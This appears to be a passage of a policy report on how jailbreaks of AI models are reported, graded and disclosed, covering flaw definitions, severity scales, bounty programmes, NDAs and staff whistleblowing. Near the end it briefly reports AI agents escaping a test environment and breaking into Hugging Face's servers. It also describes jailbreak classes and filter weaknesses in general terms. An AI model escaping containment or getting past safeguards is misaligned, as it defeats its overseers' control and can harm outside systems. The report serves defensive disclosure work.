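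Moussouris argues that this was ordinary defensive work, not a bypass, and that any attempt to stop it would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic still treated it as a minor jailbreak and blocked it, and the extra refusals that followed suggest she was right at least about the harm to defenders. The case is hard because a script that checks a patch may also show how to attack an unpatched machine.

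Project Zero's habit of publishing any flaw a vendor denies would be risky for model jailbreaks. A dangerous technique could become public because the developer misjudged it or found it convenient to deny the problem. A finder who disagrees with the developer needs someone else to consult before publishing.

### From "vulnerability" to "flaw"

Cattell and colleagues proposed a process for settling such disputes. They replace "vulnerability" with "flaw", meaning unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. The developer sets out both in a model card, a document published with the model. The intent is what the system is for and how well it should perform. The scope sets limits, and can exclude known problems that the developer doesn't expect to fix within a year. Under this definition, weapon instructions from a chatbot are a flaw if the developer promises in the card to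 block them, but not if they come from a raw model that the developer's card describes as having no protections.

The finder submits the prompts and outputs and argues that they contradict the model card. The developer checks the evidence, then decides whether the behaviour is in scope. If the developer rejects the report, the finder can appeal to an independent panel, which can look at the developer's confidential data, for example to see whether the finder picked unrepresentative failures. Once a report is accepted, an automated test repeats the examples on later versions of the model.

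Cattell and colleagues use the example of a spam filter to explain why they emphasise statistics. Everyone expects the filter to miss some messages, so a report of one missed message is of little use, while a report of an easy way to get any message through is valuable. They also recognise that some failures are unacceptable even once.

An appeal lets the two sides settle an argument without publishing the technique, which is useful if the technique is dangerous. But the developer writes the card, and since OpenAI and Anthropic both expect jailbreaks to continue, a company could list them as a known problem and exclude them all. The proposal also has little on timing. Cattell and colleagues cite Google researchers who found a way to extract ChatGPT's training data, told OpenAI privately and published after 90 days.

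The proposal had its first test in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. McGregor and colleagues report that 495 participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and submitted 200 reports. Most reports described attempts to get past the safeguards, and many consisted of a single prompt that had worked. At first, the judges paid $50 for interesting single prompts, but they received so many jailbreaks that by the end of the first day they required evidence of a more general failure, for which they paid $500. One security engineer was annoyed by the change, then learned to gather that evidence and earned $2,350 in all.

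The judges also found that some of the weakness came from how the organisers had set up OLMo's safety filter. When the filter detected a harmful request, it prompted the model to refuse instead of returning a refusal itself. The event was a useful trial of the new definition but a poor test of independent judging, because some of the judges worked for the developer. Requiring a general failure would also be a mistake for the most dangerous output, where one working recipe may be enough to cause serious harm.

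Support for the broader idea has grown since then. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) presents a call by 34 authors for standard reports, protection for researchers and shared systems for passing reports on. FLARE-AI, a reporting form released in July 2026, can send one report to several organisations. Its wider definition of a flaw covers anything that lets someone violate an "explicit or implicit policy" on safety or security, so a developer can't rule out a problem just by leaving it off the model card.

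Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) explain in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports from their reporting system at launch. One is CERT/CC, whose staff will review the reports and arrange disclosure where needed, and can issue CVE numbers, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. AI flaws are therefore beginning to enter the existing system for handling software flaws. There has been less progress on independent adjudication, and in August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still calling for an outside body to assess jailbreaks.

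### Are the differences exaggerated?

Sinha and colleagues think that AI security should grow out of software security, and they oppose separate disclosure centres for AI. They argue that attackers use whichever weakness is easiest, whether in the model or in the software around it. Three of the seven authors work at the institute that runs CERT/CC, which may make them more inclined to trust existing institutions.

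They point out that some software flaws have no complete fix either, such as Spectre and the flaws in the Border Gateway Protocol, which routes traffic between internet networks. The protocol's design is insecure, but too many networks depend on it to replace it. Engineers block the attacks they know about, make new ones harder and add other layers of protection, which is also how developers deal with jailbreaks. Most of the other differences have some parallel in software too.

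| Difference | Closest case in software | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes stop only some attempts | Spectre; incomplete patches | Most software flaws have a complete fix |
| Nobody can update downloaded models | Old devices that no longer get updates | Devices wear out, but people can copy a model's files indefinitely |
| Outsiders bear the harm | Hijacked home routers used to attack other networks | The owner can unplug the router |
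| One technique works on several companies' models | Meltdown and Spectre | Little difference |
| Results vary from run to run | Bugs that appear only when events happen in a certain order | Engineers can usually find the cause in the code |
| The evidence may be dangerous | Working attack code | A harmless program can show that the attack works |
| People dispute whether it is a flaw | Vendors that reject a report | Software has a shared definition to argue from |

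Jailbreaks do resemble some software flaws, but several of the parallels involve cases that are rare in software and normal in AI. Sinha and colleagues accept that small code changes fix many software flaws. By contrast, researchers have tried for over a decade to stop slightly altered pictures from fooling image-recognition systems, with little progress. Hard cases in software are rare enough to handle individually. Project Zero rarely has to grant an extension like the one for Spectre, but no coordinator could negotiate every jailbreak that way.

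Sinha and colleagues propose separating a class of attack from each specific version of it. Software security already does this, with one catalogue for types of weakness and another, CVE, for individual flaws. Hiding requests in a cipher, for example, would be a class and might remain a problem for years, while a particular prompt that does it would get its own report, fix and deadline. Finders could then keep using deadlines without implying that fixing one prompt had fixed the whole class.

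British officials also favour adapting the software practice. The National Cyber Security Centre and UK AISI broadly welcomed disclosure programmes for jailbreaks in September 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They did not settle how to fix reported weaknesses, how to handle attacks that transfer between models, or how to judge severity without knowing where a model is used.

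A jailbreak can harm people who don't use the model, and this is the hardest difference to fit into existing disclosure practice. When Project Zero publishes an unpatched flaw, users can switch off the software, but only the developer or a host can switch off a hosted model. A finder can still set a deadline, but if it passes without a fix, it is safer to publish only that the jailbreak exists, which model it affects and that the developer hasn't fixed it. This keeps the pressure on the developer without giving attackers the prompt.

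## How is the severity of a jailbreak judged, and who judges it?

A finder needs at least a rough idea of how severe a jailbreak is before deciding whom to tell. If the technique only reaches into the safety margin, the finder need only tell the developer, because nobody else needs to act and each extra recipient could leak the technique. If it gives amateurs working attacks on hospital networks, people outside the company need time to prepare while the developer trains a new classifier. That may justify telling a government the same day.

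The dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026 led to two proposals for grading jailbreaks. CNAS suggested four axes for the US government to use. A few days later Anthropic announced that it was drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in its Glasswing security programme, as Quartz (2026) reported. Anthropic published an early draft in July.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

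Anthropic calls its draft the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It covers only cyber misuse and has five bands: CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each band to be several times more serious than the one below it. A grader places a jailbreak in a band by scoring it on four axes. The table below combines the draft's wording with Anthropic's earlier descriptions of low and high scores, which Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reproduces.

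| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker, widely available models can do the same | Expert-level output, or much faster work for experts |
| Breadth of capability gain | How many targets and types of attack one technique works on | A single vulnerability (scores 0) | Many different targets or attacks |
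| Ease of weaponization | The effort between knowing the technique and having a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it confidential (scores 0) | Already public |

Capability gain concerns security expertise, while ease of weaponization concerns skill with language models. A jailbreak might require great skill at prompting but no knowledge of hacking. The top score of 4 for capability gain goes to a jailbreak that would help even an expert do severe damage. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because an attacker who has to pick the few working answers out of many bad ones is still supplying the expertise.

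If the capability gain is zero, the grader rates the jailbreak CJS-0 without considering how broad or well known it is. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes one of Anthropic's examples, an SQL injection (a common attack on databases) of the kind found in tutorials. A public prompt that switches off a model's safeguards for many offensive tasks is CJS-4.

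For any other jailbreak, the grader adds up the four scores, and the total determines a provisional band. Adding suits a scale whose bands rise by multiples, just as adding logarithms multiplies the underlying numbers. But it lets a low score on one axis offset a high score on another. A technique that works only once, and with difficulty, could get a modest total even if it exposes an unknown flaw in software that most large companies run.

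Anthropic's draft deals with such cases by letting a grader raise the provisional band but not lower it. One reason to raise it is an output so dangerous that it needs its own response, such as that unknown flaw. Another is that the developer can't fix the problem soon because the technique exploits one of the model's basic abilities. A grader can also raise the band if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with other unfixed ones. This rule makes it harder for a developer to argue for a lower band afterwards, though the developer can still score the axes low in the first place.

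In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also proposed a rating system. It rates jailbreaks on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*). Both proposals resemble the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives software flaws a severity score from 0 to 10.

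### The same behaviour in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in a free logging tool that a great many Java programs use. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that gets a model to find this flaw. In December 2021, assuming no other tool could find it, the jailbreak would have been extremely valuable to an attacker and scored high for capability gain. Today every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak has zero capability gain and is rated CJS-0.

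A severity score therefore needs a date and a list of the tools the grader compared. The floor rule doesn't prevent a lower score later, because a new assessment starts from the tools available at that time. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) gives the same reason why fixed limits on dangerous cyber abilities are hard to set: what is advanced today may become ordinary defensive practice.

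The comparison is harder in a live case than in the Log4Shell example, where Anthropic could assume that no other tool would find the flaw. A grader has to try the task on other models, including open-weight ones. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), staff at the data company Scale AI put 1,849 cyber misuse prompts to a range of models. The leading open-weight model gave a forbidden answer 44% of the time, while every leading closed model did so less than 16% of the time. A jailbreak adds little if it only gets a closed model to give help that an open-weight model already gives. But a weaker model's answer may be wrong or incomplete, so the grader has to compare the quality of the answers as well as the refusals.

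The grader must also decide whether to take into account other models that are easy to jailbreak. If an attacker can get the same help from Grok after a $58 search, a jailbreak of Fable 5 gives that attacker little extra. Counting Grok is realistic, but then one company's poor safeguards make another company's jailbreaks look less severe.

### The CNAS axes, and a jailbreak scored on both

CNAS designed its axes for any kind of misuse. Universality ranges from a single prompt to many prompts in one field to many prompts in several fields. Depth ranges from a single exchange to a longer conversation to an agent working on a long task. The unlocks axis measures how dangerous the output is, from minor or already available help to severe harm that would otherwise be out of reach. Diffusion measures how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak, from one sophisticated team to anyone who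 can copy a published prompt. CNAS assigns no points and gives no rule for combining the axes, so officials make the final judgement.

Suppose a researcher spends four months finding a way to make a hosted model, acting as an agent, carry out every step of a network break-in. The technique works against most kinds of targets and would help expert attackers work faster. Using it takes great skill with language models and dozens of failed attempts. Only the researcher and the developer know about it.

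| What matters | CJS axis and score | CNAS axis and score |
|---|---|---|
| Danger of the help | Capability gain: at or near the top | Unlocks: at or near the top |
| Range of tasks | Breadth: high | Universality: middle, since it works in one field |
| Skill and effort | Ease of weaponization: low | No axis |
| Length of the task | No axis | Depth: top |
| Who can get it | Discoverability: 0 | Diffusion: bottom |

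On the CJS scale, two low scores pull the total down, so the jailbreak probably falls short of critical unless the grader raises it. An official using the CNAS axes would see a long, autonomous attack with severe consequences and might well call it critical. The ratings differ mainly because CNAS leaves out effort, which lowers the CJS score, and includes depth, which CJS does not.

CNAS's result seems the better guide here. The need for skilled prompting stops amateurs, but a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service can hire skilled people, and software can handle many of the retries. The CJS scale would be more useful for a short prompt that amateurs can easily use, because most of the danger then comes from that ease of use.

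Neither scale measures whether attackers are already using the jailbreak. CVSS scores for software flaws also leave this out, along with whether the affected system is exposed to attack. Resilient Cyber recounts that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, stopped basing its patching deadlines for federal agencies on CVSS scores and adopted a wider decision process. A finder who sees criminals using a jailbreak likewise has reason to move quickly, whatever its severity band.

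### Biological and chemical misuse

The CJS scale doesn't cover biology or chemistry, where grading is harder because nobody can responsibly test a weapon recipe. Breadth would also need a different rule, since one working recipe may be enough to cause serious harm.

Developers have some standards for judging jailbreaks that elicit help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In a plan for its ASL-3 safeguards, which are meant to prevent such help, Anthropic is most concerned about universal jailbreaks that draw detailed, accurate answers to most questions in a field. This standard describes the worst case but doesn't distinguish between less severe jailbreaks.

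0DIN, which pays for reports of jailbreaks, publishes a score from 0 to 10 based on how many models and vendors a technique affects, how many subjects it works on and how dangerous the output is (0DIN, *Jailbreak Evaluation*). In March 2026 the company described modules for chemical and biological threats, among others, each of which marks an answer from 0 to 100 (Thal, 2026, *JEF Framework Expansion*). The anthrax module checks an answer for particular steps and figures, and 0DIN accepts results of 70% or more for a bounty.

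This method is quick and anyone can repeat it. But it measures how much forbidden content an answer contains, not how far the answer takes an attacker beyond published material, so an answer that recites a scientific paper could score high. 0DIN's count of affected vendors would be worth adding to the CJS and CNAS axes because it shows how many developers may need a warning.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that developers could also draw on BioTIER when they write grading rules for biology. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) present BioTIER as a test of which risky biological requests a model refuses. It grades models rather than jailbreaks, but it could help a grader identify dangerous requests. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' scores change from day to day as developers adjust their safeguards, so a grade in biology needs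 a date too.

### Keeping the secret lowers the score

Discoverability causes a problem for anyone who uses the CJS scale to decide whom to tell about a jailbreak, because the score depends partly on that decision. A technique scores 0 on this axis if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and full marks if it is public. If the researcher in the example above posted the method online, the total would rise by the full value of the axis, which could move the jailbreak up a band even though the model and the technique hadn't changed.

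Giving a jailbreak a higher severity score once it is public can reward the wrong behaviour. If the finder keeps it private, the developer can cite the low score as a reason not to tell a government or other companies. A finder who wants a faster response can raise the score by publishing the jailbreak, or can threaten to publish it.

The low score also assumes that no attacker has found the same technique independently, which nobody can verify. Mitchell's middle step on the axis, for techniques that testers could find with ordinary effort, is a better measure because the difficulty of finding a technique doesn't depend on who keeps it secret. CNAS's diffusion axis also mixes difficulty with secrecy, but this does less harm because CNAS wrote its axes for officials who already know about the jailbreak and must decide how strongly to respond.

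One remedy is to score the jailbreak twice, once as things stand and once as if the technique had leaked. The score that assumes a leak would help decide who needs a warning, and the current score would help decide how fast they must act. CVSS already records the existence of attack code separately from its base score. For difficulty, graders could use cost estimates like those in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which don't depend on whether a technique stays secret. Those estimates are for finding any universal jailbreak of a model, so graders would still have to estimate the cost of finding a particular one.

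### Should developers grade their own models?

Developers usually grade the severity of jailbreaks reported in their own models, often by rules they don't publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that a finding in one company's top category might barely matter to another. They also think developers have a motive to understate severity, because companies like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, and a confirmed universal jailbreak undermines that claim. Even FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release, finds that companies listen to its reports but dispute how severe the problems are.

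Outside reviewers have found similar weaknesses in companies' broader risk assessments. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and independent audits. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* says that in biology, companies often decide what outside testers may examine, and nothing obliges them to act on the results.

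Still, there are good reasons for a developer to grade a report first. It has the logs, knows which safeguards were running and can often reproduce the attack within hours. It also knows about other unfixed jailbreaks that might make this one worse. Grading inside the company means fewer people see the technique and any harmful output. Anthropic says it based the CJS draft partly on its own experience in preventing misuse, along with advice from industry partners and the government. In biology, even an unpublished rule can be defensible, because an attacker might learn from a detailed public one what a useful answer contains.

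These reasons justify a quick first grade better than a final one. A developer can't measure capability gain from its own logs, because that requires knowing what competitors' models can do. The developer also has a stake in the grade, as do finders, who can get more money and attention from a higher one.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish severity rules detailed enough for an expert in the field to apply, and to let finders appeal to an independent expert. If a company overruled the expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision, and the company would have to include it in published statistics. Later, an outside organisation would grade every company's reports by one standard. FAR.AI might gain work from such a system, but publishing the overruled grades would let anyone see which companies overrule experts most often. An appeal takes time, so it would be safer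 to act on the higher of the two disputed grades until the expert decides, provided any extra warnings stay confidential.

Agreeing on the rules before testing would also prevent some disputes. Oathout and colleagues recommend this, and score the user's request separately from the model's response. With separate scores in the Fable 5 case, the request to fix some code would have looked harmless, and the two sides could have focused on whether the resulting scripts were dangerous.

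People also disagree about who should maintain a common scale. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency assess severity. Resilient Cyber doubts that outsiders will trust a scale run by the companies it measures, and prefers the AI scoring system that OWASP, a software security non-profit, has been developing. The newsletter's author helped found that project, whose founding members also include people from Anthropic, Google and US government agencies. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to start a safety standards body without government oversight by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. If that body graded jailbreaks, it could make grades consistent across the three companies, but all three would still benefit from low grades.

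## Can a finder reach the developer safely?

The model's developer should hear about a jailbreak, whatever its grade, because the developer controls the safeguards. Someone who finds an ordinary software flaw can usually report it to a security address or a bug bounty (a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws). AI companies run bug bounties for their own software, but most of these programmes exclude jailbreaks. Someone who finds a jailbreak may have to sign a contract that forbids ever discussing it, or email a general mailbox where the message may go unread.

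### What each company accepts

OpenAI offers the largest reward, but only in biology. OpenAI (2026) turned its biology bounty into an ongoing private programme in July and doubled the payment for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). The target is narrow. Under the rules of an earlier round, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, a single prompt had to get answers to five set questions in a fresh chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI could choose to give a smaller award for partial success.

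OpenAI's public programmes mostly exclude jailbreaks. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty for problems such as hijacked AI agents, with a top payment of $7,500 according to SecurityWeek reporter Arghire. OpenAI said it might make exceptions for other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a discrete fix. A jailbreak that helps someone attack a hospital fits that exception badly, since it harms outsiders rather than users and rarely has a discrete fix. OpenAI (2025) also leaves jailbreaks out of its policy for assigning CVE numbers and asks finders to use "dedicated channels", but someone with a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks would struggle to find one.

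Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from its main bounty but asks finders to report them by email, with enough detail to reproduce the problem. Its May 2026 policy gives an address named after the model bug bounty, while its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) gives one for user safety. Anthropic also runs two programmes specifically for jailbreaks, with very different rules.

Google directs finders to the feedback tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them and found that a user can mark an answer as unsafe or file a legal complaint. Neither tool lets the finder describe the technique, and neither guarantees a response. Google does pay for reports of other AI flaws. Researchers had earned more than $430,000 for them by October 2025, according to SecurityWeek.

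xAI, the company behind Grok, asks finders in its security contact file to email jailbreaks to its AI safety team. The same file lists payments of $250 to $20,000 for ordinary security flaws. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) found no jailbreak bounty at xAI or at the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, and reported that Meta limited its bounties to privacy and security problems. A year later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave listed Google, Meta and xAI among the companies that exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

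| Channel | Jailbreaks accepted | Who can report | Payment | Publishing and telling others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Bio Bounty (July 2026) | Universal, biology only | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | NDA |
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty (March 2026) | Excluded, with case-by-case exceptions | Anyone | Up to $7,500 | No terms in the launch announcement |
| Anthropic, biological, chemical and nuclear bounty | Universal | Accepted applicants | Up to $25,000 in 2025 | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
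| Anthropic, cyber programme (July 2026) | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | None | May tell other affected developers; may publish once timing is agreed |
| Anthropic, email (May 2026) | Any | Anyone | None stated | Unclear, since the policy's rules are for software flaws |
| Google, product feedback | Individual responses, not techniques | Any user | None | None stated |
| xAI, email | Any | Anyone | None stated | None stated |
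| Meta, DeepSeek, Zhipu AI (July 2025) | No jailbreak bounty | | | |

Since August 2026, OpenAI has more than quadrupled its typical rewards for ordinary software flaws rated medium, high or critical, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, November 2026). At the July rate, a universal biology jailbreak earns less than a third of the new maximum for a software flaw.

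Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite an earlier warning from Anthropic that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market. Anthropic's cyber programme pays nothing. A finder who wants money can try an outside buyer, but 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists only $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's guardrails. A universal jailbreak of Fable 5 is probably expensive to find, so few people will search for one without pay unless they want the publicity or already work in the field.

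### Anthropic's two sets of rules

For biological, chemical and nuclear jailbreaks, Anthropic runs a closed programme. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak of a system the company had not yet released. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, participants must not reveal any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without express consent.

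The cyber programme has nearly the opposite rules. Anthropic opened it in July 2026, after Fable 5 returned to the market. It runs on HackerOne, a website many companies use to receive flaw reports. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA. The finder can report the same jailbreak to other affected developers, and can publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the contrast better than any difference in danger. The US government had just restricted Fable 5 over an alleged cyber jailbreak, and Anthropic needed to show it could handle the next report well. The timing supports their explanation, but biology also gives Anthropic a reason to be stricter. A leaked weapon recipe remains dangerous after Anthropic fixes the model, and the people who test whether the model will produce one may need vetting.

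That reason justifies keeping the prompts and outputs secret, but not stopping a participant from saying, after a fix, that a jailbreak existed, or from warning another developer whose model has the same weakness. The biology NDA departs from Anthropic's general disclosure policy, which asks researchers to send separate reports to every affected AI company and promises never to restrict them from reporting similar flaws elsewhere.

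The open programme is also narrow. Someone whose technique unlocks help with both hacking and chemistry could report the hacking part to the open programme or submit everything to the closed one. The second option might pay, but the finder could lose the right to warn anyone else.

### What an NDA protects, and for how long

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) mainly guards against details of the jailbreak leaking before it is fixed. The developer has often never met the finder, and a contract gives the developer some assurance that the finder will wait. An NDA can also make the developer more willing to let outsiders test a model before release, as Anthropic did in 2025. Jailbreaks found at that stage can still be fixed before any customer uses the model.

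The objection to these contracts is that they last long after the jailbreak is fixed. OpenAI's contract covers "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that such terms protect companies' reputations more than they protect the public. Governments and customers can't learn how often safeguards fail or how quickly a company repairs them. It is also unclear whether a participant may warn a second developer about a jailbreak that works on both companies' models.

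The contracts may also keep good testers away. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asking why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Users of Hacker News, a technology forum, made similar complaints about OpenAI's biology bounty. One said the subject matched their interests but thought signing an NDA was "a lot to ask". These comments don't show how many skilled people refused to take part. But a finder who refuses to sign and has no other channel may post the jailbreak publicly, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave say many jailbreakers do.

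Forum users also complained that participants have no recourse if OpenAI rejects their report. The term "findings" may cover rejected reports, so a participant could be denied the reward and still be barred from publishing. Letting participants publish whatever the company rejects would be dangerous, but they should at least be able to show a rejected report to an independent expert.

OpenAI already uses a milder rule for software. Under its CVE policy, it asks the finder to keep a flaw confidential while engineers work on it, and the two sides then agree on a publication date. The narrower NDA that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose for jailbreaks would also explicitly let participants tell governments and other affected developers. Those exceptions carry some risk of a leak, but the narrower NDA would keep most of the protection that a broader one gives before a fix.

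### Testing without the developer's permission

A finder can get into trouble before reporting anything. Looking for a jailbreak usually means asking the model for things the developer's usage policy forbids. Longpre and Appel note that terms of service may also prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and that a broad reading of those terms can deter research. A tester's account may look just like an attacker's to the staff or software monitoring the model.

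Some companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue, report or ban people who test in good faith within stated rules. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that follows its disclosure policy, but it alone decides whether the researcher acted in good faith, and it doesn't mention account bans in the promise. The main bounty policy puts jailbreaks out of scope, and the 2025 policy excludes adversarial testing of models. So someone who emails a jailbreak to Anthropic, as it asks in the policies, can't be sure the legal promise covers the testing that produced it.

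Longpre and Appel recommend a stronger version, in which a developer would commit to taking no legal action without evidence that the researcher broke its published rules. The developer would then have to point to a broken rule instead of declaring that the researcher lacked good faith. A researcher could also tell from the rules in advance which tests were safe to run.

Anthropic's policy also limits when a finder can publish. The company supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them not to tell outsiders that a flaw even exists until it gives written permission. It refers researchers to HackerOne's disclosure guidelines but sets no deadline of its own for giving that permission. Anthropic usually gives other companies 90 days, but a finder who held it to the same deadline without its agreement could lose the safe harbour.

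### When nobody answers

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper found what he describes as a universal jailbreak of xAI's model and emailed it to the company's safety address. He says he attached screenshots of several extremely harmful responses, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance for building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

On its *Trust & Safety* page, xAI promises to take every report seriously. Staff may have read the email and fixed the problem without replying, and only Barton-Cooper has described the exchange publicly. Still, without a reply, he couldn't tell whether the model was still dangerous. Publishing the technique to force a reply would be reckless, so the next step for a finder in that position is to contact a coordinator or someone else who can reach the right team.

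Reaching a developer often depends on personal contacts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say they have had to approach people on the relevant teams to get attention for their findings, which most researchers can't do. Longpre and Appel think an email address alone is a poor reporting system. The finder needs a way to report anonymously and to keep talking to the developer while the developer reproduces and fixes the problem, and the developer needs a way to sort the reports. For software flaws, Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days, and OpenAI aims to do the same. Extending that commitment to jailbreaks would be a modest step.

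Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that some developers may stay silent because they fear being sued. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that when a developer documents a model's risks, "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". If a company acknowledges a jailbreak and someone later uses it to cause harm, the acknowledgement shows that the company knew about it.

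They cite SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, as evidence that companies worry about liability. OpenAI testified for the bill in April 2026 and later retreated after public criticism, while Anthropic opposed it from the start. OpenAI's testimony shows that it cared about lawsuits, but not that fear of lawsuits leads any company to ignore jailbreak reports. OpenAI is one of the two companies that pay for such reports. Ignoring an email may also not help a company much, since the email is a record of the warning. Fear of liability is a plausible explanation for a company's silence, but a small or disorganised safety team could also be the cause.

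### What it takes to run a reporting programme

Developers have a practical reason to be cautious about starting a programme for jailbreak reports. In September 2025, the National Cyber Security Centre and UK AISI jointly warned that sorting and managing the reports could take considerable work. They also thought a developer should have good basic security in place first. A programme doesn't make a model safer by itself, because somebody still has to fix the problems that people report.

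According to Infosecurity Magazine, the two agencies recommended that a developer:

- define the scope clearly, so that participants know what counts as success
- review its own safeguards and deal with the first weaknesses before inviting outsiders
- make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example with unique numbers and tools for copying and sharing them

OpenAI's biology bounty follows the first recommendation well, since its five fixed questions make it fairly clear what counts as a universal jailbreak. Google's feedback buttons fall short of the third recommendation, because engineers can't learn how to reproduce the technique from a complaint about one answer. The agencies left open how public such programmes should be and what would persuade people to take part.

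Sorting reports has become harder since they wrote. Technology companies complain that a flood of poorly researched, AI-generated bug reports makes real vulnerabilities harder to spot (Garland, 2026, *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*). GitHub, the code-hosting service, now has separate public and private bounties (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Jailbreak programmes are likely to attract the same kind of report, and each one may take many attempts to check.

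Vetting applicants, as OpenAI does in biology, reduces the number of reports. It doesn't require accepted applicants to stay silent permanently, so workload doesn't justify an indefinite NDA. Vetting also doesn't help someone who discovers a jailbreak by accident and has never applied.

The advice about readiness applies best to bounties, which encourage more people to attack a model. People will still find jailbreaks if the developer isn't ready to pay for them, so it needs a way to receive reports. A form with fields for the model, date, technique and success rate would be enough to start, with a person reading the urgent cases. For the most dangerous output, the developer should use the form to ask finders to describe the response first and wait for a secure way to send it.

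### Employees as finders

A developer's own red-teamers and automated searches find many jailbreaks. An employee can show the technique to the safeguards team the same day and doesn't need an outside channel. If managers dismiss the report or delay the fix, the employee may want to tell an evaluator or another developer. But employees usually owe their employer confidentiality already, so they can't avoid that duty by declining to sign an NDA, as an outsider can.

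California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects some employees who report serious risks. Developers may not punish employees whose job is to handle critical safety risks for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A jailbreak that gives real help with a biological weapon might qualify, but many serious ones would not. The protection also doesn't cover telling a rival developer or a journalist.

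A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how unclear the limits on outside contact can be, even for people whose job includes it. The company said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, published by ABC News, 2026) reports both sides' accounts, and neither account, as reported, mentions a jailbreak.

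OpenAI said that an investigation found the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details. The researchers accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests before safety. In a letter to the company's safety oversight groups, they said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly.

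Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident in July, when its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni worked with other companies on commitments to ensure AI systems can still be monitored. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

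Outsiders don't know what the researchers shared, so they can't judge whether OpenAI had good grounds. Staff who find a serious jailbreak may also be unsure what they can tell an outside evaluator. A developer could reduce this uncertainty by naming in advance the outside bodies that staff may contact, the details they must remove, and a person other than their manager who can approve an urgent disclosure.

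## When should other developers be told?

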